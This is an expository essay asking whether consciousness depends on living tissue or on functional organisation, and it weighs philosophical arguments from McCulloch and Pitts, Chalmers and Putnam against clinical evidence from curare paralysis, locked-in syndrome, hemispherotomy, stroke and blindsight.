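# Does consciousness need living tissue, or only the organisation of a switching network?

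## The claim that organisation matters and tissue does not

Substrate independence is the claim that consciousness depends on a system's organisation and not on its substrate, the material it is made of, such as the living cells of a brain or the silicon of a computer chip. Consciousness here means having experiences at all, such as seeing red or feeling pain, not intelligence or self-knowledge. If the claim is true, a network made of other parts but with the same organisation as a brain would have the same experiences as the brain. Biological naturalists hold instead that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. Seth (2025) defends one such view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

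Philosophers have mostly fought this out with thought experiments, but medicine has something to add, because people lose muscles, nerves and parts of their brains and can often tell others what changed. A simple case for substrate independence starts from such losses:

1. A person can lose muscles and bones, or all use of them, without losing consciousness.
2. Damage to neurons, the brain's signalling cells, does alter consciousness, and some damage ends it.
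3. What neurons contribute to consciousness is switching, inside a very complicated network.
4. Other things can switch, and other things can form networks.
5. Living tissue is therefore not essential to consciousness.

The dispute is over step 3. Medical observation supports the steps about muscles and neurons, and engineers build switches from many materials, although nobody has built a network that matches a human brain. But when a neuron dies, it stops switching and also stops burning sugar, releasing chemicals and maintaining its membrane. A doctor cannot tell which of these losses mattered just from the fact that brain damage alters experience. The conclusion requires that switching be the only thing a neuron supplies that consciousness needs.

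Critics call that assumption the Neuron Doctrine, the view that electrical impulses are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition and consciousness. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a critic of the doctrine might mean several things. Perhaps the chemistry itself matters. Perhaps the brain's processes have to be continuous, whereas a switch has only a few separate states. Or the impulses might be only part of the procedure the brain carries out, in which case a machine could carry out the rest as well. Only the claim about chemistry directly supports the need for living tissue.

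### What a switching element does

A switching element is a part that takes one of a few states according to its inputs. The standard model of a neuron as such a part goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. In its textbook form the unit has inputs x₁ to xₙ, each either 0 or 1. Each input has a weight w, a number that sets how much it counts, and the unit has a threshold θ. The rule is:

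output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

The numerical weights were added later. In the 1943 version, a neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses, the junctions where other neurons act on it, are active at nearly the same moment. A single active inhibitory synapse stops it from firing.

A unit with two inputs, each weighted 1, and a threshold of 2 acts as an AND gate. It switches on only when both inputs are on.

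| Input A | Input B | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An idealised neuron follows this table if it receives one synapse from each of two other neurons and fires only when both synapses are active. A transistor, which is an electrically controlled switch, can follow it too. Two input voltages feed through equal resistors to its control terminal, so the terminal sits at their average, and the transistor turns on only when that average is well above half the full voltage. A water valve follows the table if two side pipes push on a piston held shut by a spring too stiff for either pipe to move alone. Water flows down the main pipe only when both side pipes are under pressure, and it can then push the next valve. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) uses the same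 example, an AND gate in a circuit or in water pipes, for two systems that process information identically but differ physically.

The claim is about what large networks of switching units can do, since nobody thinks that a single AND gate is conscious. McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any condition built from "and", "or", "and not" and fixed delays, some network has a neuron that fires exactly when the condition holds. They also stated that a network that can read, write on and move a tape can compute exactly the same numbers as a Turing machine, the mathematician Alan Turing's abstract model of calculation by fixed rules. From this they drew the sweeping conclusion that activity in the network realises every idea and every sensation.

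McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper supports the claim that switches can reproduce a neural network's pattern of firing, but none of its theorems shows whether that pattern is all that experience requires. The mathematics assumes that neurons fire all-or-none, that their wiring does not change, and that the only significant delays occur at synapses. Where real neurons break these assumptions, for example by learning, McCulloch and Pitts showed that a larger network of fixed units could stand in for them. But they wrote of this substitution that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation", and they traced short-term changes in a neuron's responsiveness to continuous electrical and chemical variables.

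### Functional organisation and grain

To say that a brain and a set of valves share an organisation, one needs a definition that mentions neither. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives one in three parts. A functional organisation consists of:

- a number of abstract components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
- a set of dependency relations, which fix how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the earlier states.

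The AND gate is a small example of an organisation, with three two-state components (A, B and the output unit) and one rule that links them. A physical system realises an organisation when we can divide it into parts whose causes and effects match the specification. The match has to cover what the system would do with other inputs as well as what it is doing now.

The same object has many organisations, depending on the grain of the description, or how finely it divides the object into parts. Chalmers notes that one could probably describe a brain as a system of two components, its halves, but this would leave out nearly everything of interest. At a finer grain the components are single neurons, and at an even finer grain they are the molecules inside each neuron. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe moving from a fine grain to a coarse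 one as grouping together all the detailed states whose differences do not affect the property of interest. On their account, the right grain for consciousness is the coarsest one that keeps every distinction that matters to it. Theories of consciousness disagree about which grain that is.

Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough. If other brain cells turn out to play a separate role, they count as components too. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organisation at this grain and are in corresponding states. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin might have the same organisation as a waking one but would not have the same experiences.

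His principle of organisational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to those of the original. He means this as a law of nature in the actual world, so an opponent cannot refute it merely by imagining an isomorph that feels nothing. He supports it with a thought experiment in which chips replace a person's neurons a few at a time, which he says makes the principle plausible but does not prove it.

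The strength of the invariance principle depends heavily on how finely the organisation is described. If the description has to include the chemistry inside each cell, perhaps only something very like a living cell could have the same organisation, and a defender of invariance and a biological naturalist would have little to disagree about in practice. The principle is much bolder if the components are neurons, because what happens inside a neuron then matters only insofar as it changes how that neuron affects the others.

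### From Babbage's wheels to the octopus

The idea that material is incidental is older than these definitions. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that it does not matter to the theory that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity. His example was the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed. It would have stored its numbers with wheels and cards, without electricity, yet all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. Turing concluded that anyone looking for similarities between brain and machine should look for mathematical analogies of function.

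Turing, however, was writing about thinking, which he judged by conversation. He also accepted that the nervous system is not a machine with separate states, because a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron can make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. He answered that a digital machine could still give the right sort of replies, so a questioner could not use the difference to tell them apart. This gives a match in behaviour but leaves open whether experience comes with it, and Turing himself allowed that there is some mystery about consciousness.

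The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the idea to feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a thought, a desire or a pain is its role in the system, not its internal constitution. The role is a causal job, such as pumping blood, and the realiser is the physical mechanism that does it, which could be muscle or titanium. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is such a role. He described an organism by a table that gives, for every combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of each movement. On this account, an organism is in pain when it has a suitable table and receives inputs of a certain kind, such as those that normally signal damage. The table does not specify what the internal states are made of, although Putnam did take the physical make-up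 of the sense organs and muscles as given.

In his best-known argument, Putnam reasoned that if pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, the same state must occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses when they are in pain, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. He admitted that evolution might have produced the same state twice, as it produced nearly the same eye in octopuses and mammals, but he thought it far more likely that different physical states do the same job in different animals. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisability.

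An octopus's brain has a different layout from a mammal's, but it too consists of living neurons. The octopus is therefore some evidence that experience does not need one particular anatomy, but almost no evidence that it can occur without life.

### Three claims that people run together

Much confusion comes from moving between two claims of very different strength. The weaker, multiple realisability, is that some material other than human brain tissue could be conscious. The much stronger claim, substrate independence, is that anything with the right organisation would be conscious, whatever its material. Chandaria and colleagues warn that evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second. Magnets, for example, can be made of iron, nickel or cobalt, but not of copper cut to the same shape. A biological naturalist can accept conscious octopuses, and even conscious aliens with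 an unfamiliar biochemistry, and still deny that a network of valves would feel anything.

Computational functionalism is the claim that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. It adds two assumptions to functionalism, that the relevant roles are computational and that a machine running the right program fills them. A functionalist can reject the first assumption. For example, Chandaria and colleagues mention the view that pain's role includes affecting hormones and regulating the body, which is more than processing data. Computational functionalism also doesn't settle whether digital computers can be conscious. Campero and colleagues observe that someone might think the mind is analogue computation, which uses continuously varying quantities and which digital machines do not carry out. Someone else might reject computational functionalism and still think a digital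 machine could be conscious because of how its hardware is built.

If the five-step argument works, it supports substrate independence. It applies to programs only if a computer running a program has the brain's organisation, which is a separate question about what happens inside computers.

### How a case could tell the views apart

Any case, real or imagined, keeps or changes two things: the tissue and the organisation. That gives four possibilities.

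| | Organisation kept | Organisation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tissue kept** | A healthy brain from one moment to the next. Both sides expect experience to continue. | Living neurons with different connections. Defenders of organisation expect experience to change. Anyone who thinks living tissue is enough by itself expects it to survive. |
| **Tissue changed** | The same network in another material. Defenders of organisation expect the same experience. Biological naturalists expect it to change or disappear. | Most injury and disease. Both sides expect experience to change or disappear. |

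Testing whether consciousness depends on living tissue or on organisation requires a case in which one changes and the other stays the same. Most brain damage doesn't provide such a case, because when a neuron dies, its connections are lost too. A patient who goes blind after losing part of the brain has lost both tissue and wiring, so either view can explain the blindness.

Rewiring living tissue tests whether tissue is sufficient for consciousness, but few biological naturalists say it is. They say it is necessary, which can be tested only by changing the material while keeping the organisation intact. Whether the organisation is intact depends on the level of detail considered. A chip that copies a neuron's firing keeps the organisation at the level of neurons but not at the level of molecules, so people can disagree about whether only the material has changed.

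The evidence is also a problem, because nobody can observe another person's experience directly. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that all empirical tests of consciousness rest on behavioural reports. Researchers show someone a picture and ask what they saw, for example, or look for signs that an unresponsive patient is aware. If organisation fixes behaviour, then a person whose material changes while their organisation stays the same will say what they would have said before, including that nothing has changed. Both sides expect that report, so Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that no experiment could support the view that tissue matters to consciousness while making no difference to information processing. That is a serious weakness in a scientific theory, though they grant that the view could still be true. Distrusting reports is also a problem. Turing remarked that anyone who refuses all outward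 evidence of a mind has no grounds for crediting other people with one, and that we usually get around this by politely assuming that everyone thinks.

Silence is weaker evidence than speech, since a person may have experiences but be unable to report them. Doctors therefore divide consciousness into two components. Arousal is being awake, which they judge mainly by whether the eyes open. Awareness is experiencing oneself or the surroundings, which they look for in responses such as following a command. The two usually rise and fall together, but a dreamer has experiences without being awake, and some patients with brain damage open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking yet give no sign of experiencing anything. The argument about tissue concerns awareness. An injury can end awareness indirectly, by removing the arousal that normally supports it, while much of the network for seeing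 and feeling is still in place.

Four parts of the brain matter most for judging such injuries. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the two hemispheres, and its activity varies with what a person sees, hears, feels and plans. The thalamus, a paired cluster of cells near the centre of the brain, passes most sensory signals to the cortex and receives signals back from it. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain under the hemispheres, helps to coordinate movement and contains most of the brain's neurons. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, and groups of cells in it control breathing and keep the rest of the brain awake. The fibres that carry commands from the cortex to the muscles also pass through the brainstem, mostly just in front of these cells, so a small injury to the front of the brainstem can stop nearly all movement but leave the person awake.

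## People who are conscious but cannot move

Muscles and bones seem to be the parts of the body least necessary for consciousness. An amputee loses both in one limb and stays conscious, and may even feel pain in the missing limb. But amputation leaves most of the body in place. A stronger test would disable every muscle at once, and anaesthetists have a drug that nearly does this.

### Paralysed and awake

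Hunters in Central and South America used curare to paralyse their prey. Its purified ingredient, d-tubocurarine, blocks the receptors through which nerves signal to skeletal muscles, so the brain still sends commands but the muscles do not contract. When anaesthetists began using the drug in the 1940s, they did not know whether it also sedated people. If it did not, a patient might be awake during an operation and unable to say so. Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* describes how the anaesthetist Scott Smith tested the drug on himself in 1946 to find out.

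*The Lack of Cerebral Effects of d-Tubocurarine*, published by Smith and three colleagues in 1947, reports an experiment in which Smith was paralysed without anaesthetic. His colleagues injected him with about two and a half times the dose of the drug that stops a person breathing, and ventilated him while he could not move at all. When the drug wore off, he described what had happened around him. He had stayed conscious and clear-headed, and the drug had not dulled pain.

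This account came from one man, who had helped to plan the experiment and was describing it from memory. Later researchers got answers during the paralysis itself. In 2015 Schuller and colleagues paralysed ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia, after inflating a blood pressure cuff on one arm to keep the drug out of the hand. The volunteers answered questions with hand signals throughout. They received two drugs in turn. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a review of such experiments, they said succinylcholine made the whole body feel profoundly heavy, whereas rocuronium felt like lying comfortably at rest. Many were anxious, and one felt that they were going to die. Schuller, Voss and Barry (2024) published these accounts in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* because the same thing happens to patients by accident. The trial protocol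 *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder* puts the rate of such awareness at 0.1 to 0.2% in operating rooms, and at 3.3 to 7.4% among survivors who received a paralysing drug in an emergency department.

The rocuronium reports are especially useful because, if feedback from moving muscles were a large part of what makes a person conscious, suddenly losing it ought to feel like more than a rest. But the muscles stay alive and attached, so the experiments show that consciousness can continue for a while when muscles do nothing, but they don't show that it could continue in a person who had never had muscles.

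### Locked-in syndrome

An injury to the brainstem can produce a similar paralysis that lasts for years. The injury is usually in the ventral pons, the front of the brainstem's middle section, and is usually caused by a blocked artery. *Locked-In Syndrome* (Halan, Ortiz and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 139 patients, 82 of whom had lost tissue there because its blood supply failed.

Two bundles of fibres run through this region. The corticospinal tracts carry commands from the cortex to the spinal cord, and damage to them on both sides paralyses the arms and legs. The corticobulbar tracts carry commands to the nerves of the face, tongue and throat, so damage to them takes away speech, swallowing and facial expression. The injury often reaches the cells that turn the eyes sideways. But the centre for vertical eye movements survives because it lies higher up, in the midbrain, and the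 patient can still open their eyes and blink. Most of the fibres that carry touch and pain pass beside the injury, so these senses usually survive, as does hearing. Keme-Ebi and Asindi (2008), in *Locked–in Syndrome in a Nigerian male with Multiple Sclerosis*, note that the patient stays conscious because the injury spares the brainstem's arousal system.

Such a patient may look comatose, and often a relative or nurse notices that the eyes are responding. The patient can then answer yes or no by blinking or looking up, and can spell words by choosing letters as someone recites the alphabet. The French magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir this way. In one survey of 88 patients that Halan and colleagues include, 62% communicated with their eyes, with or without a device, and 92% could convey more than yes or no. Some had recovered speech.

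People who are conscious but cannot move give mixed reports of their lives, and much of what they report is not about consciousness. Low scores for quality of life come mostly from the loss of movement. Depression is more common than in healthy people, and attention and memory can suffer, particularly early on. In a Swedish follow-up of ten patients, seven were still alive and three had a good quality of life. For the argument about tissue, what these people answer matters less than the fact that they understand the question and have answered it over years.

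Keme-Ebi and Asindi's patient, a 41-year-old university lecturer, lay motionless and mute for five months but reacted to what people said by moving or blinking his eyes. He then slowly recovered, and went back to work about a year after falling ill. Tests found his thinking intact, but he could not recall most of what had happened during those months. If his doctors had relied only on what a patient remembers, as the 1947 experiment largely did, they might have concluded that he had been unconscious for much of the time.

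### Finding awareness without any movement

In total locked-in syndrome, even the eyes stop moving, so the patient has no way to signal. Many other people with brain injuries are in a similar position because the damage has impaired their control of movement, whatever its effect on their awareness. Such a patient has cognitive motor dissociation if they do not move on command at the bedside but their brain activity shows that they are following the commands.

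Researchers give the patient a mental task, such as imagining playing tennis or repeatedly trying to open and close a hand, then ask the patient to rest, and they repeat the cycle several times. Meanwhile, they record either blood flow in the brain, with functional MRI, or its electrical activity, with electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). If the recordings change reliably with the instructions, the patient has probably heard them, understood them and kept to the task.

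Toker and Monti (2025), in *Different diseases, same circuits*, put the share of behaviourally unresponsive patients with this dissociation at about 25%. Bodien and colleagues had found the same proportion in 2024 (60 of 241 patients). The researchers in the 2024 study also gave the tasks to 112 patients who could visibly follow commands and detected a response in only 43, so the test missed about 62% of them. A failed test is weak evidence that someone is unaware, since the patient may be deaf, asleep, confused or unable to concentrate. The rate of false alarms is harder to establish, because no group of brain-injured patients is known for certain to lack awareness.

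Toker and Monti cite estimates that doctors who examine patients at the bedside without a standard scale misdiagnose up to 40% of those with disorders of consciousness. These patients show how easily paralysis can hide consciousness, but they also have widespread brain damage, so they are a less clear test of whether muscles matter to consciousness than a healthy volunteer paralysed with curare.

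Reading awareness from the resting EEG would be much simpler, because the patient would not have to do anything. Anaesthetists use monitors for this, including the bispectral index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is usually between 40 and 60 during surgery. In Schuller's awake volunteers, the median reading fell to 66 after succinylcholine and 73 after rocuronium, with some readings in the forties. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* notes that the EEG had not changed, apart from the absence of eye movements and of electrical noise from the muscles. The readings fell because the monitor's score had depended partly on that noise, which it counted towards wakefulness.

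Research measures can fail in the same way. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues analysed recordings from six healthy volunteers who were awake, then awake and paralysed, then sedated and paralysed. They trained a computer program to tell ordinary waking from sedation, then used it to classify five-second stretches of the awake paralysis. The program labelled every stretch unaware when it used a popular measure of how varied the signal is, but got 93% right when it used the strength of the alpha rhythm, a wave of 8 to 13 cycles a second. The sample was small and nobody could confirm that the sedated volunteers were unaware, but the first measure clearly failed on volunteers who were awake.

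### Does a brain need a body?

The people described so far could not move, but nearly all their other bodily functions continued. Their hearts beat, their guts digested food, and their glands released hormones that reached the brain through the blood. A critic can therefore accept all the evidence above and still hold that a brain needs a body to be conscious. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, for instance, argues that the nervous system continually maps the state of the body, and that the basic feeling of being a self arises from this mapping.

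The usual reply is that a brain in a vat would have the same experiences as a brain in a head if a supercomputer fed it the right signals. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) ask what engineers would have to build to achieve this, and find more and more requirements.

Thompson and Cosmelli begin with how to keep a brain alive in a vat. It needs a fluid that brings oxygen and glucose and removes waste, a pump, and vessels that send more fluid to whichever tissue is active. Each area's needs change from moment to moment with activity that the brain generates itself, so an outside controller cannot set the supply in advance. The brain and its life support have to regulate each other. The brain also needs sensory input. For vision, a device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's own commands to move the eyes, without upsetting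 the life support. It could not store a response to every possible command, because the possibilities multiply too fast. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it controls, which would make the vat a surrogate body.

Thompson and Cosmelli infer that brain and body cannot be separated when explaining consciousness, and that we should expect its minimal basis to be a whole organism. The philosopher Ned Block disagrees. He accepts that the body causes experiences but denies that it partly constitutes them. On his view, if the brain state that goes with an experience arose by chance in a brain without a body, the experience would occur too. Thompson and Cosmelli compare that brain to a stomach outside a body, which might make all the movements of digestion without digesting anything.

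Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, makes the more empirical point that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with experience in both content and timing. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that studies looking for such cells compare one experience with another in people who are already conscious, so they may reveal why someone sees a face and not a house, but not why the person is conscious at all. This criticism of the studies seems right, but it gives no positive reason to think that the missing explanation lies in the body, and the brainstem's arousal system is an obvious alternative.

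Paralysis also raises a problem for one half of their proposal. They define a body as a system that sustains itself and controls its own sensory and motor contact with the world. A volunteer on curare has lost almost all motor control and needs a ventilator to breathe, yet is conscious. So if consciousness needs a body from moment to moment, it must depend on something like the regulation of blood and organs, not the ability to act.

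Their paper says that the surrogate body need not resemble ours in its material, only in its functional organisation. This qualification is crucial to the dispute about living tissue, because it means the vat argument could succeed completely and still allow a body of plastic and steel. The argument extends what must be copied from the organisation of a brain to that of a brain with a body, but it does not by itself show that any of it must be alive. Showing that would require the further claim that only living things can sustain themselves in the relevant way, which is a claim about metabolism and needs its own defence.

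"Consciousness needs a body" can therefore mean at least three things, and the evidence bears on them differently.

| What might be needed | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| A body at each moment | Paralysis shows that movement is not needed for minutes or, in locked-in patients with only their eyes, for years. It does not remove signals from the heart, gut and glands. |
| A body during development | Smith, the volunteers and the locked-in patients all grew up with working bodies, so their cases cannot test this. |
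| Something that does the body's job | The ventilator did the work of Smith's breathing muscles. Whether a machine could do all of the body's work is untested. |

If a brain needs a body to develop consciousness, that would matter greatly to anyone building a conscious network from nothing, but much less to someone replacing parts of an adult, whose brain already carries the effects of having had a body. If the body matters only for the job it does, that fits functionalism. Patients have lived awake with artificial hearts, so a machine can do the heart's job too.

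### Cortex cut off from body and brainstem

Hemispherotomy cuts part of the cortex off from the body more completely than any paralysis does. Surgeons sometimes perform it on children with severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. They cut the fibres that connect the diseased half of the cortex to the thalamus, the brainstem and the other half, but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected half can no longer receive signals from the senses, except perhaps from smell, or send any to the muscles. The child wakes up and talks using the other hemisphere, but nobody can ask the isolated one whether it is conscious.

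Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini raised the possibility that such tissue could be an "island of awareness", with its own experiences, perhaps like dreams, that never reach the outside world. Brain scans of two children seemed to support this idea, as activity in the isolated side resembled that of minimally conscious patients, who show slight and fluctuating signs of awareness. A larger study also found that regions in the isolated side still rose and fell in activity together, in the networks normal for a resting brain. But these networks can also persist in coma, deep sleep and anaesthesia.

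All three then joined a study that recorded the isolated cortex directly. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) analysed EEGs from ten children at a hospital in Milan. The children were recorded awake, before surgery and again between about seven months and three years after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large rear portion in the other three. The researchers excluded epileptic activity and analysed the background activity.

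They measured slow waves, below 2 cycles a second, which are typical of deep sleep. They also measured how the signal's power P falls as frequency f rises, which is roughly

P(f) ≈ c × f^β

where c is a constant and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. A more negative β means a steeper fall, with more of the power in slow waves. In earlier work β had tracked the level of consciousness across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury, including in people who were dreaming under ketamine or locked in.

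After surgery, slow-wave power rose and β fell on the isolated side in all ten children, while neither changed significantly on the connected side. Compared with recordings of 44 healthy children awake and napping, activity on the connected side resembled wakefulness, while activity on the isolated side fell between the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep. However, the isolated side's slow waves were smaller on average than in normal sleep, and it lacked the short bursts called spindles, as one would expect without the thalamus that generates them.

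Muscle noise, which distorted the measures in Halder's experiment, is less likely to explain the result here. Colombo and colleagues removed as much of it as they could, used only frequencies below 20 cycles a second, where there is less of it, and compared two sides of the same head at the same time. But when Halder and colleagues restricted the exponent to a similar frequency range, the computer still tended to classify awake, paralysed people as unaware.

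Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. That is the more likely reading, but some people woken from deep sleep report experiences, so slow waves do not prove that experience is absent. The evidence that the exponent tracks consciousness comes from people with whole brains, who could usually say afterwards whether they had experienced anything. Nobody knows whether it means the same in half a cortex with no thalamus. Nineteen scalp electrodes could also miss a small region in a different state. The tissue was already diseased before surgery, and its exponent then resembled that of light sleep.

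If the isolated cortex feels nothing, living human cortex with a blood supply and much of its local wiring is not enough for consciousness. Defenders of organisation would point to the connections that the surgery cut, and a biological naturalist could point to the chemicals that fibres from the brainstem can no longer release there. If the cortex does feel something, experience can continue without any nerve signals from the heart, gut or limbs. It would still depend on the body, because the child's heart and lungs supply the cortex with blood, which also carries hormones.

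## Stroke: which losses of neurons end consciousness

Hemispherotomy leaves the disconnected cortex alive, whereas a stroke destroys cells and connections together. Comparing strokes in different places can still show whether consciousness depends on how many neurons survive or on which ones. A patient who has lost a billion neurons is often further from unconsciousness than one who has lost a fraction of that number. We would expect the opposite if every living neuron added a little to consciousness just by being alive.

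### How a blocked artery kills neurons

Most strokes happen when something, usually a clot, blocks an artery supplying the brain. *Molecular Communication of a Dying Neuron in Stroke* gives the share as 87%, and bleeding accounts for most of the rest. Neurons store very little fuel, so without oxygen and glucose from the blood they soon run short of ATP, the molecule that powers most of a cell's work. Communication across synapses needs a lot of energy, and it fails first. *Excitatory Synaptic Transmission in Ischemic Stroke* reports that in rodents, synapses stop transmitting well before the neurons themselves deteriorate.

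The starved neurons then release large amounts of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, which makes the neurons that receive it more likely to fire. The cells that normally clear glutamate lack the energy to do so, so it builds up and opens channels in the membranes of nearby neurons. Calcium pours in, and the excess starts the processes by which a cell destroys itself. *New insights in ferroptosis* describes this overload as one of the earliest mechanisms of damage in a stroke.

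Neurons die in the core of the affected area, where almost no blood arrives. The surrounding tissue, called the penumbra, still gets some blood from neighbouring arteries. Neurons there can stop firing but stay alive, and they may recover if doctors dissolve the clot or pull it out in time.

The brain stops working much sooner than it dies. In 1943 Ralph Rossen and colleagues stopped the blood flow to the brains of volunteers by inflating a cuff around their necks, and they typically lost consciousness in less than ten seconds. Visible damage to neurons takes minutes to appear, according to *Current Trends in Stroke Biomarkers*. For a short time, then, an unconscious person's neurons are all still alive and connected, but their activity has stopped. This counts against the view that living, properly connected neurons are enough for consciousness even when they are silent. We can't tell from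 this whether the missing activity is switching or metabolism, because a lack of oxygen disrupts both.

### Counting the losses

The best-known figures for the damage come from *Time is brain* (2006), in which the neurologist Jeffrey Saver combined published estimates of the size and speed of strokes with estimates of how many neurons the forebrain contains. The forebrain is the part of the brain above the brainstem, including the cortex and thalamus but not the cerebellum. Saver took it to have 22 billion neurons. A typical stroke in one of its large arteries destroys 54 millilitres of tissue over about ten hours. The calculation is in effect:

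neurons lost = neurons in the forebrain × (volume destroyed ÷ volume of the forebrain)

His results imply a forebrain of about one litre, so this gives 22 billion × 0.054, or about 1.2 billion neurons. The last column below multiplies his hourly figures by ten.

| Lost | Each minute | Each hour | Typical large stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.9 million | 120 million | 1.2 billion |
| Synapses | 14 billion | 830 billion | 8.3 trillion |
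| Insulated nerve fibres | 12 km | 714 km | 7,140 km |

These figures are averages, and the rate of loss varies enormously between patients. Desai, Rocha and colleagues (2019), in *High Variability in Neuronal Loss*, applied the same method to 415 patients with a blocked large artery. The mean was close to Saver's, at 2 million neurons a minute, but the median was only 0.9 million, and individual rates ranged from under 35,000 to over 27 million. *Predictors of Infarct Growth in Patients with Large Vessel Occlusion* estimated a higher average, 3 million a minute, from the growth of the damaged area on brain scans. Much of the variation depends on how much blood neighbouring arteries can supply, and *Tissue clock-guided prediction and intervention of futile recanalization* reports that in some patients the damaged area barely grows for many hours. Doctors need the rate to judge how long they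 have to act, but the total number of neurons lost matters more for the question about consciousness.

In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, so 1.2 billion is about 1.4% of the total. They dissolved each brain into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons, and counted samples.

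| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% |
| Cortex, with the white matter under it | 16 billion | 19% |
| Everything else, including the thalamus and brainstem | 0.7 billion | just under 1% |

The total is widely cited but uncertain. The mathematician Alain Goriely argued in 2025 that too few brains were counted to support such an exact number, and that the true average could differ from it by billions. In Azevedo's count, only about 17 billion neurons are outside the cerebellum, while Saver's figure for the forebrain alone is 22 billion. But nobody disputes that the cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons.

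By Saver's figures, a typical large stroke destroys about 5.5% of the neurons in the forebrain, or about 1.4% of those in the whole brain. Even if every neuron lost were in the cortex, the loss would be about 7% of cortical neurons. With Azevedo's lower count for the forebrain, the loss would be about 0.9 billion neurons, or 1.1% of those in the brain.

Saver also calculated that an untreated stroke destroys as many neurons in an hour as normal ageing does in 3.6 years. Ten hours would therefore destroy as many as ageing from 40 to 76, though estimates of neuron loss in normal ageing are rough. A healthy 76-year-old is conscious and can usually speak and walk, but a stroke patient who loses the same number of neurons within hours, all in one part of the brain, may never speak or walk again.

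### What a large stroke takes away

Damage to one hemisphere doesn't typically cause coma, a state in which the eyes stay closed and the patient shows neither arousal nor awareness. Egawa, Ader and Claassen (2024), in *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, explain that coma usually requires extensive damage to both hemispheres or a smaller injury in a strategic place. A patient with a large stroke on one side loses particular abilities instead. A stroke on the left often takes away speech and the use of the right arm. One on the right may leave a patient unaware of the left side of space, so they eat only the food on the right half of the plate.

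Some strokes remove one kind of experience and spare the rest. Damage to a region on the underside of the cortex, towards the back, can leave a person seeing only in shades of grey. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman who could no longer see movement after blocked veins damaged a higher area on both sides of her brain. She could recognise objects and colours, but had trouble pouring tea because the liquid seemed frozen and she could not see it rising in the cup.

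A very large stroke can cause coma after a day or two, when the damaged hemisphere swells and presses on the brainstem or the other hemisphere, causing a second injury there.

Such selective losses fit the idea that the contents of experience depend on connections. The neurons for colour and the neurons for movement are broadly similar cells that differ mainly in where their signals come from and go to. This is also compatible with the view that only living cells can produce experience, because their wiring could still determine which experience they produce.

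### Seeing without knowing it, and the reverse

Most signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Losing it on one side blinds a person in the opposite half of the visual field, and losing it on both sides blinds them completely. In the early 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a man known as D.B., whose surgeons had removed part of this area on the right. D.B. said he saw nothing on his left. But when the researchers persuaded him to guess, he could point to a light there and tell a horizontal line from one at another angle far more often than chance, an ability Weiskrantz named blindsight.

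A patient known as T.N. lost the primary visual cortex on both sides in two strokes. He was blind on every ordinary test, but Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported in 2008 that he walked down a corridor full of boxes and other objects without his stick and without hitting any of them. Smaller pathways that bypass the missing area probably carried signals from his eyes to other parts of his brain.

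Researchers disagree about what these patients experience. Some patients report a vague feeling that something has moved, and the philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that blindsight may be very poor conscious vision that patients are reluctant to call seeing. If blindsight is unconscious, as it is usually interpreted, living, active neurons can do a good deal of visual processing without producing any visual experience. That would again show that living neurons responding to light are not enough for visual experience, but it would not show what the lost area contributed.

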